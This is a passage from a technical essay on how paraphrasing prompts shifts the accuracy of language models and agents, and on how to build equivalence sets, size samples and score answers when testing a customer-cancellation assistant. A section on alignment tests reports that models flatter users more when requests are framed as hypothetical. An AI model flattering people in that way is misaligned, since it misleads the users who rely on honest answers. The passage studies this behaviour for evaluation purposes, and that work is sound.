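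This is the reverse of the order Kostić's team found, but it is weak evidence against their finding because a valid response can still be incorrect. The procedure for changing structure also replaced some terms, mixing the two kinds of change that Kostić's team had separated. One supposed synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the body, was "stethoscope".

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Sense and Sensitivity*, with physicians for comparison. They started from 1,954 cases, including patients' Reddit posts and exam vignettes, and produced 6,232 versions. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender mattered medically. Others made the description more colourful (emotional or colloquial) or more uncertain. For each version, the rater decided whether the patient could manage at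 home, whether to see a clinician in person, and whether a test or referral was needed.

Ten physicians supplied 7,356 judgements, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version. Five models answered every question three times, and each model's majority answer was scored. GPT-4o reached 91.7% on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but it lost 10.11 points when the tone was colourful, and Qwen 2.5 32B lost 15.91. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.62 points.

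A livelier description might change what a doctor should do, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four changes of gender and tone, MedGemma lost 1.3 points, Llama 3.3 70B 3.5, GPT-4o 3.6, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8, but their stability is expected because the cases were selected for it. GPT-4o's loss is smaller than its headline figure, while the losses for Qwen and DeepSeek are still large.

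This suggests testing the cancellation assistant with requests written in different moods, as well as with synonyms. For example, "I'm sick of this, just kill my plan" and "sorry, I think I might need to stop my plan?" both ask for a cancellation.

People also phrase questions in ways that hint at the answer they expect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Wallace, 2026) compared positively and negatively framed questions about treatments, using 6,614 pairs and eight models. Both questions in a pair came with the same expert-selected documents, but the framing systematically affected which way the models said the evidence pointed. The effect did not differ significantly between technical and plain language. Questions that lean towards opposite answers aren't quite paraphrases, but the evidence behind the answer is the same. A customer who writes "I can still get a refund, right?" should be told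 the same policy as one who writes "I suppose it's too late for a refund?"

An accuracy score can hide this kind of instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions caused no detectable change in accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, but a changed diagnosis matters to the patient even when average accuracy is stable.

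Specialised training doesn't reliably make a model's answers robust to rewording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that medical models were sometimes more robust than general ones and sometimes less. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so an operator can't reliably identify unstable answers by looking for low confidence.

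A specialist model trained on a single wording can look much better than it is if it is tested only on that wording. *RetiJev* (2026) trained a small eye-care model on notes in one standard wording. The model scored 99.6% on new cases written that way, compared with 87.2% for a general model more than 30 times its size. On paraphrased notes, the specialist fell to 83.0% and the general model to 84.7%.

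### Tests of honesty and flattery

Developers also run alignment tests, which check, for example, whether a model is honest or whether it tells users what they want to hear. The results of these tests also depend on wording, but the evidence so far is thin. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small group ran 26 variations of a few prompts on 14 models to test for honesty, attempts at persuasion and flattery. They had ranked the variations by expected effect, from formatting and typing errors as the smallest to changes of tone and sentiment as the largest.

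The results did not follow that order, and the more capable models were not steadier in general. Only one effect was consistent: models were more flattering when a request was presented as hypothetical. This was especially true of the weaker models, and a few older Llama models accounted for much of that pattern.

The group repeated each original prompt 20 times, a good control for how much scores vary without rewording. On flattery, nearly all the models changed more when prompts were reworded than when they were repeated. But each test used only two or three base prompts, so the failure to find an order among kinds of rewording is weak evidence that none exists. It is at least a reason not to write a standard that tests typing errors first and skips changes of tone if the model passes.

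### Agents

An agent can go wrong in more ways than a model that answers one question. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a misread instruction can affect later actions. The cancellation assistant might take "end my plan" as a request to change plans, then look up the alternatives and offer an upgrade, with each step reasonable given the one before.

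Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on 14 models with two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, worded as a user might naturally phrase it.

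The outcome measure was a prompt robustness ratio, which is accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Sensitivity to paraphrase varied considerably between models. The newest models were generally slightly less sensitive, but not consistently.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which continues this work, lists 15 agents with ratios from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the lowest ratio has an accuracy of 52.8%, so a buyer who compared accuracy alone would slightly prefer it to the agent with the highest ratio, which has an accuracy of 50.3%. If the ratios applied directly to those figures, accuracy on reworded tasks would drop to about 40% for the first agent and about 48% for the second.

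High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, have ratios between 0.84 and 0.90. The tracker's latest additions include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences between agents mean little because one benchmark has only 26 tasks.

The agents handled tool failures better than new wording. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, with faults such as login or tool-call errors, and computed the same kind of ratio. In the tracker, the ratio ranges from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight of the 15 agents score 1.00. Every agent has a higher ratio for tool failures than for paraphrases, though one differs by only 0.01.

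Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, while an agent that misreads a request gets no such signal. The comparison also depends on the failure rate, since a rate of 50% would presumably have done more harm than one of 20%. Still, an operator who has tested the cancellation assistant against outages has learned little about how it handles unfamiliar phrasing.

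Newer evidence from robotics is more encouraging. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested robots with a default instruction, a vague one that left out object names or details, and a specific one that included them. When general-purpose models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, controlled the robots, success rates under the best and worst instructions differed by 0.9 to 4.5 points, or 1.9% to 6.4% of the success rate under the default instruction. For systems trained end to end to turn images and instructions into movements, the median difference was 42% of the default success rate.

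These instructions gave the robot different amounts of information, which should make the test harder than one with pure paraphrases. The small gaps therefore suggest that recent general models can be quite robust to wording on some tasks. Robustness does not imply competence, however, as the system with Haiku 5.5 completed only 51.6% of its tasks under the default instruction.

### What a mathematical account can explain

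None of these experiments explains why a particular rewording changes an answer. Liu and Chu offer a partial explanation with the upper bound described in the first section. They derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation of the next token's log probability near one prompt. With h₀ and h₁ again as the vectors for two wordings,

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder,

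where g is the gradient at h₀, the direction in which the log probability rises fastest. The remainder shrinks with the square of the distance between the prompts, so for close prompts they leave it out. The bound is the largest size that the remaining product can have.

For example, if g has length 0.1 and the prompts are 5 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5. A token with a probability of 40% under one wording would then have between about 24% and 66% under the other.

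The account predicts that models will be most sensitive where equivalent prompts lie far apart and the gradient is steep. Liu and Chu found that the bound correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's responses vary between equivalent prompts. They also found that the template typically influenced the model's scores for possible next tokens more than the question did. That fits the larger changes in ranking that Mizrahi's team found when they reworded shared instructions, though it doesn't prove the cause is the same.

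The bound leaves out the direction of the change. Written in full, the product is

g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step from one wording to the other. If the step points along the gradient, the token becomes more likely. If it points the other way, the token becomes less likely, and at a right angle almost nothing happens, however far apart the prompts are. The bound drops the cosine, so it can't say why replacing "excludes" with "lacks" hurt Flan-T5-large and helped Flan-T5-XL.

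A change in probability also needn't change the answer, because at temperature zero the model switches only when another token becomes the most probable. If the probability of "cancel" falls from 90% to 70%, the assistant still cancels, but a fall from 51% to 45% could make it pause the subscription instead. Predicting which customers get a different result would require knowing the top token's lead as well as the bound.

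The expansion is even further from explaining what agents do, because it covers one next token, while an agent produces thousands and reads the results of its actions in between. An early difference can disappear when the agent checks the customer's account, or it can change the rest of the conversation.

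## Choosing which wordings to test, and how many

Customers can ask to cancel a subscription in more ways than anyone could test. Before the first run, a tester has to decide which wordings count as the same request, how many to test, and how to choose them. An equivalence set is the set of wordings that a standard requires a system to treat alike.

Adding a single wording to a test can change the conclusion about how sensitive a model is. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave three models MMLU questions under four versions of the prompt. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the choice of prompt explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score (its squared standard error). A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it broke off before the end. Counting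 those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by the prompt to 70%. Messing had a sound reason to exclude this version, since it did not ask for the same answer format, but a tester with a looser definition of equivalent wordings would have called the same models highly sensitive.

### Building the set

For text that the operator writes, a rule is usually enough, such as the grammar that Sclar and colleagues used to generate formats. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, extends the idea by listing the parts of a prompt that can vary, giving each a range of permitted values, and drawing combinations at random to build several versions of the test. For the cancellation assistant, three separators, two styles of capitals and six orders of "cancel", "pause" and "refund" would make 36 templates. Anyone who reads the rule can list the same 36 without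 arguing about meaning. But a rule covers only the changes its author thought of, and no practical rule would cover everything customers type.

A language model can write hundreds of customer-like messages, even before the service has any customers, but their quality varies, so they need to be checked. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce instructions by rephrasing an existing one, by describing the task first and then writing new ones, or by doing similar work in three separate requests. They accepted 79% to 96% of the results, depending on the method and the tasks. Describing the task first worked best on the word puzzles and worst on the harder BIG-bench tasks. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write candidates and keeps only those that preserve the meaning of the task.

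Generated messages can pass such a check and still differ from what people write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of the people's messages. The models also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before being asked. The same service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

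Asking a model for more realistic messages may not help. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more like human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The choice of model matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the service agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so two assessors who used different customer models could reach different verdicts on the same assistant. Both experiments used whole conversations, which differed in more than wording.

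A random sample of real requests from the company's chat records avoids this problem, because it contains short, rude and misspelled messages in the proportions in which customers send them. But a new service has no records, and customers' messages contain personal data that the company may not be free to reuse. Somebody also has to read each message and decide what the customer wanted, whereas the meaning of a generated paraphrase is already known. Old emails to human staff are a possible substitute before launch, although people may write differently to a machine.

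To test the cancellation assistant, the company needs a rule for its template, generated messages while it develops the service, and real requests to support its claim to customers. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

### When a change of wording is not trivial

Wahle's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. It also shows that whether two sentences are paraphrases can depend on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. Similarly, "cancel my plan" and "cancel my family plan" are the same request only if the customer has one plan.

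Wahle objects to treating paraphrase as a yes-or-no matter because that hides which linguistic changes preserved the meaning and which altered it. A standard still has to include or exclude each wording. The practical test is whether the same action would be right for both the original message and the reworded one, rather than whether they mean the same in general.

Even then, tone and urgency cause disputes. "Cancel it now" and "please cancel it at some point" both ask for a cancellation, but the first customer may want it today and the second may be happy to wait until the billing period ends. "I've asked three times, cancel the damn thing" is also a complaint, which company policy may require the assistant to pass to a person. But politeness should not affect whether a customer gets a refund. The standard can settle most of these cases by listing what must stay the same, such as the identity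 check, the subscription cancelled and the end date, and what may vary, such as the length and warmth of the reply.

Researchers often treat a wide range of wordings as equivalent. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, the study that introduced PromptSensiScore, wrote 12 prompts per task in four styles. Some were plain, while others gave the model a role, added emotional encouragement, or specified requirements for the output. This is a reasonable way to study the habits of different users, but it would be harder to defend as an equivalence set for a certificate. A prompt with an output requirement asks for something that the plain prompt doesn't, so a system could fail for following its instructions.

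Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 questions about values and culture in nine styles. GPT-4.1 answered them and rated, from 0 to 5, how close each rewritten question was to the original and how close the answers were. The table shows the average ratings for five of the styles.

| Style | Similarity of the questions | Similarity of the answers |
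|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| Different formatting | 4.89 | 3.44 |
| Encouraging a quick, intuitive answer | 4.94 | 3.11 |
| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 |

One question asked for a ranking of six social values. The aggressive version produced a different order without any reasons, and the polite version produced a discussion of several possible priorities instead of one list. Leaving out the reasons is arguably fine, since a curt question may call for a short answer, but the tone of the question shouldn't affect whether safety ranks above equality. The low ratings may also be due to chance, because each answer was compared with a single reference answer, and GPT-4.1 might have given a different ranking if asked the original question again.

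### Checking the wordings

Human raters are the obvious check on an equivalence set, but their agreement can look better than it is. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, a second rater also checked 375 of the generated instructions, and both raters accepted more than 85% of that sample. When most wordings are acceptable, however, two careless raters will also agree most of the time. If each accepts 90% at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

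κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two raters agreed on 90% of cases, κ would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive. The team reported both κ and plain agreement, which varied but were generally high.

Raters can also agree that two wordings mean the same thing and miss a difference that matters. Someone reading Messing's fifth prompt sees the same exam question and could easily overlook the missing instruction about letters. Messing's criterion is more useful than a general question about meaning because it requires all versions to keep the same task or grading rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

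For customer messages, a better check is to ask what should happen next, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with their physicians. The subscription company could have two experienced employees read each reworded message without seeing the original and write down the right action. It would keep the message if both name the action the original calls for. This takes longer than asking whether two messages mean the same thing, and employees may still misread slang or dialect they don't use themselves.

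Whether manually checking the wordings is worthwhile depends on the claim. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the incorrect instructions barely changed how models ranked, and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. That makes sense for rankings based on some 200 wordings, since the few bad ones are far outnumbered and affect all models. In a pass/fail test that allows no failures, one bad wording can make a good system fail. If 10% of generated messages are invalid, a test with 59 generated messages will contain about six invalid ones.

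Automatic checks are cheaper, but the simplest ones count shared words, which is an unreliable measure of meaning. In Wahle's examples, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning and leaves every other word in place. A cancellation service can't rely on such a check alone, because it could confuse "cancel" with "don't cancel".

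A language model can judge meaning much better than a word count can, but its errors are harder to notice. Sotic and Kamps warn that using GPT-4.1 both to answer and to judge may bias the results. A model that decides which wordings enter the test can also filter out those the assistant is likely to misread. If it misreads an unusual message, it will reject the message as not equivalent, and an assistant built on a similar model would probably have misread it too. A tester can guard against this by keeping the rejected messages and having people read a random sample of them.

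### Typical wordings and the worst ones

Once the tester has a valid set of wordings, they can draw from it at random or search it for wordings that fail. A random draw can support a claim about how often the assistant succeeds, such as "the assistant correctly handles at least 95% of cancellation requests". A search can show that particular failures exist, for example that at least one ordinary wording brings the success rate down to 60%. Searching is much better at finding rare faults. If 1% of wordings fail, 59 random draws have a 55% chance of missing all of them. But a search doesn't show how many customers will encounter the faults it finds, because it selects wordings that fail, regardless of how common they are.

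A standard also can't list the worst wordings in advance. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for paraphrases that ranked among the worst for every model tested and found almost none. It was also nearly impossible to predict a model's worst prompt without running that model. A list of phrases that an older assistant handled badly is therefore a weak test of a newer one.

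The more wordings a search tries, the lower the worst score it is likely to find. Suppose that scores under different wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, an illustrative figure. The worst of ten random wordings will then score about 7.7 points below the average, and the worst of 100 about 12.5 points below. Strict accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the system gets it right under every wording, also depends on the number tested. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes it from the accuracy expected over paraphrases and from the share of items answered correctly under at least one. If each wording independently gives the right result 98% of the time, strict accuracy is about 82% with ten wordings and 36% with 50. Readers therefore can't interpret a worst-case or strict figure without knowing how many wordings were tested.

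By the same arithmetic, a developer that tries ten wordings and publishes only the best result can expect to gain about 7.7 points over its average. Messing cites a case from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, in which Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top scorer's result. In Messing's simulation with language models as the judges, picking the best of 27 variants gained 56 rating points when the ranking relied on one judge and one prompt, but 32 when it averaged over three judges and five prompts. A standard can remove much of the temptation to report selectively by having the assessor draw the wordings after the developer has finalized the system.

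The company can use both methods to test the cancellation assistant. During development, it can search for phrases that break the assistant and fix the faults. It then needs a fresh random sample to support its claim, because success on the repaired phrases proves little about other phrases. If it also searches for the best version of its own template, it should confirm that version's score on new test items, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, because the original score will partly reflect luck.

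### How many wordings an average needs

Suppose a tester runs W wordings on the same n items and averages all the results. If b is the standard deviation between the wordings' true scores and c the standard deviation between items, the variance of the average is roughly

Var(average) ≈ b²/W + c²/n.

The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of this. For a success rate near 80%, a single item has a standard deviation of about 40 points, so 400 items contribute an error of 40/√400 = 2 points. If the standard deviation between wordings is 5 points, again an illustrative figure, the standard error is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 points, for one wording and √(25/10 + 4), or about 2.5 points, for ten.

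| Number of wordings | 400 items | 1,600 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Quadrupling the number of items hardly helps a tester who uses one wording, because more items don't reduce the 5 points of error that come from the choice of wording. With 40 wordings, the items become the main source of error, so adding more of them helps.

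Messing's full formula has more terms, including one for wordings that help on some items and hurt on others, and one for differences between repeated runs. Both of these terms shrink as the tester adds either wordings or items, so the two-term version is adequate for planning. It fails when a language model grades the answers, because the choice of grader adds another source of error. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, disagreement among three such graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

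When a test ignores the wording term, a larger sample can make the result look more precise while making it more misleading. Using Chatbot Arena data, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests, from one judge and one prompt. The intervals worked reasonably well with a sample of 100 matches between models, but with 2,000 matches they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average over all judges and prompts.

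A tester can often reduce the wording error without adding runs. Running ten wordings on all 400 items takes 4,000 runs. Giving each wording its own 40 items takes only 400, and the standard error is still about 2.5 points because the test has the same number of wordings and items. Drawing a new random wording for each item also takes 400 runs and lowers the standard error to about 2 points. Mizrahi and colleagues did this to estimate average scores for OpenAI's models on a small budget, repeating the procedure 20 times. However, this method doesn't give any single wording enough runs to show whether it is a bad one.

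Customers' wordings usually need less of this care than the company's template, because a test built from 400 real messages already contains up to 400 different wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly rewords each item separately. It divides the variation in results into item difficulty, the effect of rewording and differences between runs. Its main results use a simpler analysis that combines the last two, so the figure it reports for rewording is an upper limit on that effect.

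The between-wording standard deviation has to be measured on the system itself. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Scores differed fairly little between templates when averaged over all 57 subjects, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Part of that gap is chance, since each subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark. Still, a company whose assistant does one narrow job should not assume that a small spread on a broad benchmark applies to its assistant.

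A pilot test can estimate the standard deviation across wordings, but it needs more than a few wordings. With W wordings, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(2(W − 1)), which is 41% for four wordings and 24% for ten. If a pilot with ten wordings gives a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could easily be 4 or 6, and a cautious tester would plan for 6.

### Estimating many templates from few runs

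Testing an assistant under each of 100 templates costs a company more. With 400 test conversations, the full grid has 40,000 cells, one for every combination of template and conversation. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, a method that estimates the results for most of these cells.

It borrows a model from educational testing, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the template takes the student's place. In the simplest version, each template i has a quality θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct result is

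P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

A template with a quality of 1 would succeed about 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and about 27% on an item of difficulty 2. For a template with a quality of 0, the rates would be 50% and 12%.

The tester first chooses which cells to run. A purely random choice would leave some templates with hardly any results, so PromptEval always picks a template with the fewest runs so far, and then one of the least-used items it hasn't yet tried with that template. With a budget of 800 runs, each of the 100 templates would get eight conversations, and each conversation would appear under two templates. The software then finds the qualities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, which takes seconds on a laptop. Finally, it estimates each template's score as

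score = (correct results observed + sum of predicted probabilities for the other items) / number of items.

If a template succeeded in six of its eight conversations and the predictions for the other 392 add up to 310, its estimated score is 316/400, or 79%. The eight results alone would have given 75%, and one more failure would have cut that to 62.5%. The model's estimate is steadier because it accounts for how easy or hard those eight conversations were, as estimated from the other templates' results.

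Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for which they already had the full grid, so they could check the estimates. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using as many runs as two ordinary single-template evaluations. On the hard BIG-bench tasks, 200 runs, about 1.15% of the grid, were usually enough for a good estimate of the median template's score. Versions that also used features of the templates' text, such as line breaks and colons, generally did better than the simplest one.

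The method is weakest at the extremes of the distribution, which usually need more runs. This matters for a usage standard because, for consumer services, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the fifth percentile, the score that only 5% of templates fall below, to measure what users unfamiliar with prompting will get. The formula also assumes that a better template is better on every item. If one template works well for cancellations but badly for refunds, a single quality score will hide the difference, and the company would do better to analyse cancellations and refunds separately.

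PromptEval also takes the pool of templates as given. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool is now the key challenge. In one experiment, they had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of a grading prompt and cut them to 100 by deleting ones that were too similar. That produces a varied pool, but a phrasing that turned up a thousand times may count no more than one that turned up once. An average over the pool would match real use only by chance.

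### Passing without a failure

Some claims need a pass or a fail for each wording instead of an average score. For these, if 59 randomly drawn wordings all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the population they came from would pass. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299 randomly drawn wordings that all pass.

The reasoning works backwards from the possibility that the claim is false. If only 95% of wordings pass, the chance that one random wording passes is 0.95, and the chance that N of them all pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. For 58 wordings this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. A system that falls short of the claim would therefore get through the test less than 5% of the time. In general, for a required share q, the tester needs

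N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(q),

which gives 59 for q = 0.95 and 299 for q = 0.99.

Even a good system can easily fail this test. The table shows the chance of passing for systems of different quality, both for the test that requires no failures among 59 wordings and for a version that allows one failure among 93, which supports the same claim.

| True share of wordings that pass | No failures in 59 | At most one failure in 93 | No failures in 299 |
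|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 94% | Over 99% | 74% |

An assistant that handles 99% of wordings correctly would fail the 59-wording test almost half the time, so the company may prefer the 93-wording version. It has to choose before the test begins. If a tester sees one failure in 59 and then decides to draw 34 more, the assistant gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. The confidence is also lost if the tester repairs the fault and continues from wording 60. After a repair, the count starts again with new wordings.

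The claim covers only the population the tester samples from. If the company picks 59 messages at random from its records, common phrasings appear more often than rare ones, and the claim concerns the share of requests. If it first removes duplicates, the claim concerns the share of distinct wordings, and a phrase used by one customer counts as much as a phrase used by thousands. If each wording gets only one run, the 95% applies to single attempts, and a wording that works nine times out of ten may pass by chance. If a model writes 59 variations on "I want to cancel my subscription", the claim covers only what that model would write from that sentence and the same instructions.

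A sample that represents all customers may include too few messages from any one group. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States carry out retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. If one in ten of the subscription company's customers writes in a particular dialect, a random sample of 59 messages will include about six from that group. If all six pass, the company can claim a success rate of only about 61% for the group. To promise 95% to each group, the company has to draw 59 messages from each.

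Neither number applies outside the population sampled. The calculation assumes that every wording had its proper chance of selection, and a wording from elsewhere had none. Suppose the assistant passes a test on 59 messages typed on the company's website, and the company then connects it to a telephone line that turns speech into text. If calls make up a fifth of all requests, the test supports a claim of success on at least 95% of the other four fifths, which is 76% of the total. The assistant might do just as well on the telephone, but the company needs to test it on a sample of transcribed calls to find out.

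## Separating changed behaviour from scoring errors and random variation

A difference in scores between two wordings doesn't prove that the wording changed the system's behaviour. The grader may have misread some answers, or the system may vary from run to run on the same wording. Suppose the cancellation assistant tells one customer "Your subscription is cancelled" and another "Done, we won't bill you after June". A script that searches replies for the word "cancelled" would count the second as a failure, although both customers got what they asked for. An assistant that fails one request in five at random will sometimes fail on "please end my plan" and succeed on "I want to cancel my subscription", even if the phrasing makes no difference.

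### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity earlier researchers reported comes from how those researchers scored the answers. The team tested four small open models and three closed ones from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 templates, paraphrased by GPT-4o, that also differed in how they labelled the options and told the model to state its choice.

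The study compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the tested model gives to the answer options and ignores what it would have written. For open questions, the conventional method used a set of rules to compare the model's reply with a reference answer. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer.

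Both conventional scoring methods can fail when the template changes. One template asks the model to reply "The answer is [choice]", so the most likely first token is probably "The", and the small probabilities left for the letters may not reliably indicate which option the model would name. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is scored by counting words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years".

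On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. Model rankings also varied less between templates with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under both templates and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Each row uses the same models for both scoring methods.

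| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional scorer, which simplified each formula and checked whether it equalled the reference, did as well as the judge. A tester therefore needs a scorer that recognises equivalent answers, but the scorer doesn't have to be a language model. For the cancellation assistant, the tester could score most cases by checking the billing records.

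The judge's better scoring also cut the standard deviation for an older model, Llama 2 7B, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so improvements in newer models don't fully explain the low figures. This casts doubt on some of the large spreads reported in earlier work. Sclar and colleagues, for example, found a spread of 76 points with a model from the same family, and scoring by probabilities may have widened it.

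A model's average score can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the other 27%, and 48% for GPQA Diamond, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, though the team presents the results as evidence of stability. Strict answer matching can't explain these differences, because people did the marking. Chance might explain some of them, because the team relied on temperature zero to rule out random variation, and that setting doesn't completely eliminate it.

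Hua and colleagues make a strong case that conventional scoring exaggerates how much benchmark averages and rankings change when prompts are reworded. They give much less reason to believe that a particular customer will get the same result with different wording.

### Failures that better scoring can't remove

A judge can allow for differences in phrasing, but scoring can't change what a model did. If the cancellation assistant pauses a subscription instead of ending it, the customer will get another bill whatever score the reply receives. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested self-directed agents in simulated public services, rewording their prompts without changing the meaning. A Llama agent produced work in 30% of runs under one wording and 100% under another. In an education scenario, a Qwen agent stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under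 one rewording and in all under another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but a difference between none and all ten would very rarely occur by chance.

Software that needs an exact format also rejects correct answers in other formats. One task in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, required models to give their verdicts in JSON. MiniMax-M3 produced readable JSON in only 34% of its 872 replies, compared with at least 97.8% for the other systems, and got no marks for the verdict in the rest. A more lenient search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70% of those verdicts were right. The strict score badly understates how well MiniMax-M3 judges applicants, but it roughly reflects how well the model would work for a company whose software discards replies it can't read.

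A formatting fault can also hide other faults in the same reply. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, checked 3,997 replies from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models against a required structure, and 1,126 failed. The most common fault was a code fence, a pair of marks that makes text display as code, which appeared around 681 of the failed replies. After Verma removed the fences, only 48% of those replies passed, and most of the rest broke a length limit. A tester who dismissed every code fence as cosmetic would have missed other faults in about half of those replies.

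The scorer should therefore match whatever receives the output. The billing software has to execute the assistant's command, so a test should run the command through the company's production parser, including any step that strips code fences. A customer reads the confirmation, so a person or a model can grade it by meaning. A conversation should count as a success only if it passes both checks.

### Model judges are sensitive to wording too

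A tester who uses a language model to score answers adds a second system whose output may change with the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge dialogues, summaries and answers to questions, using five versions of each judging prompt. Human reviewers rated the versions as describing much the same task. The paper reports agreement as Fleiss' κ, which extends Cohen's κ to more than two sets of ratings.

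| Who judged, and how | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|
| Models, same prompt repeated five times | 0.89 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
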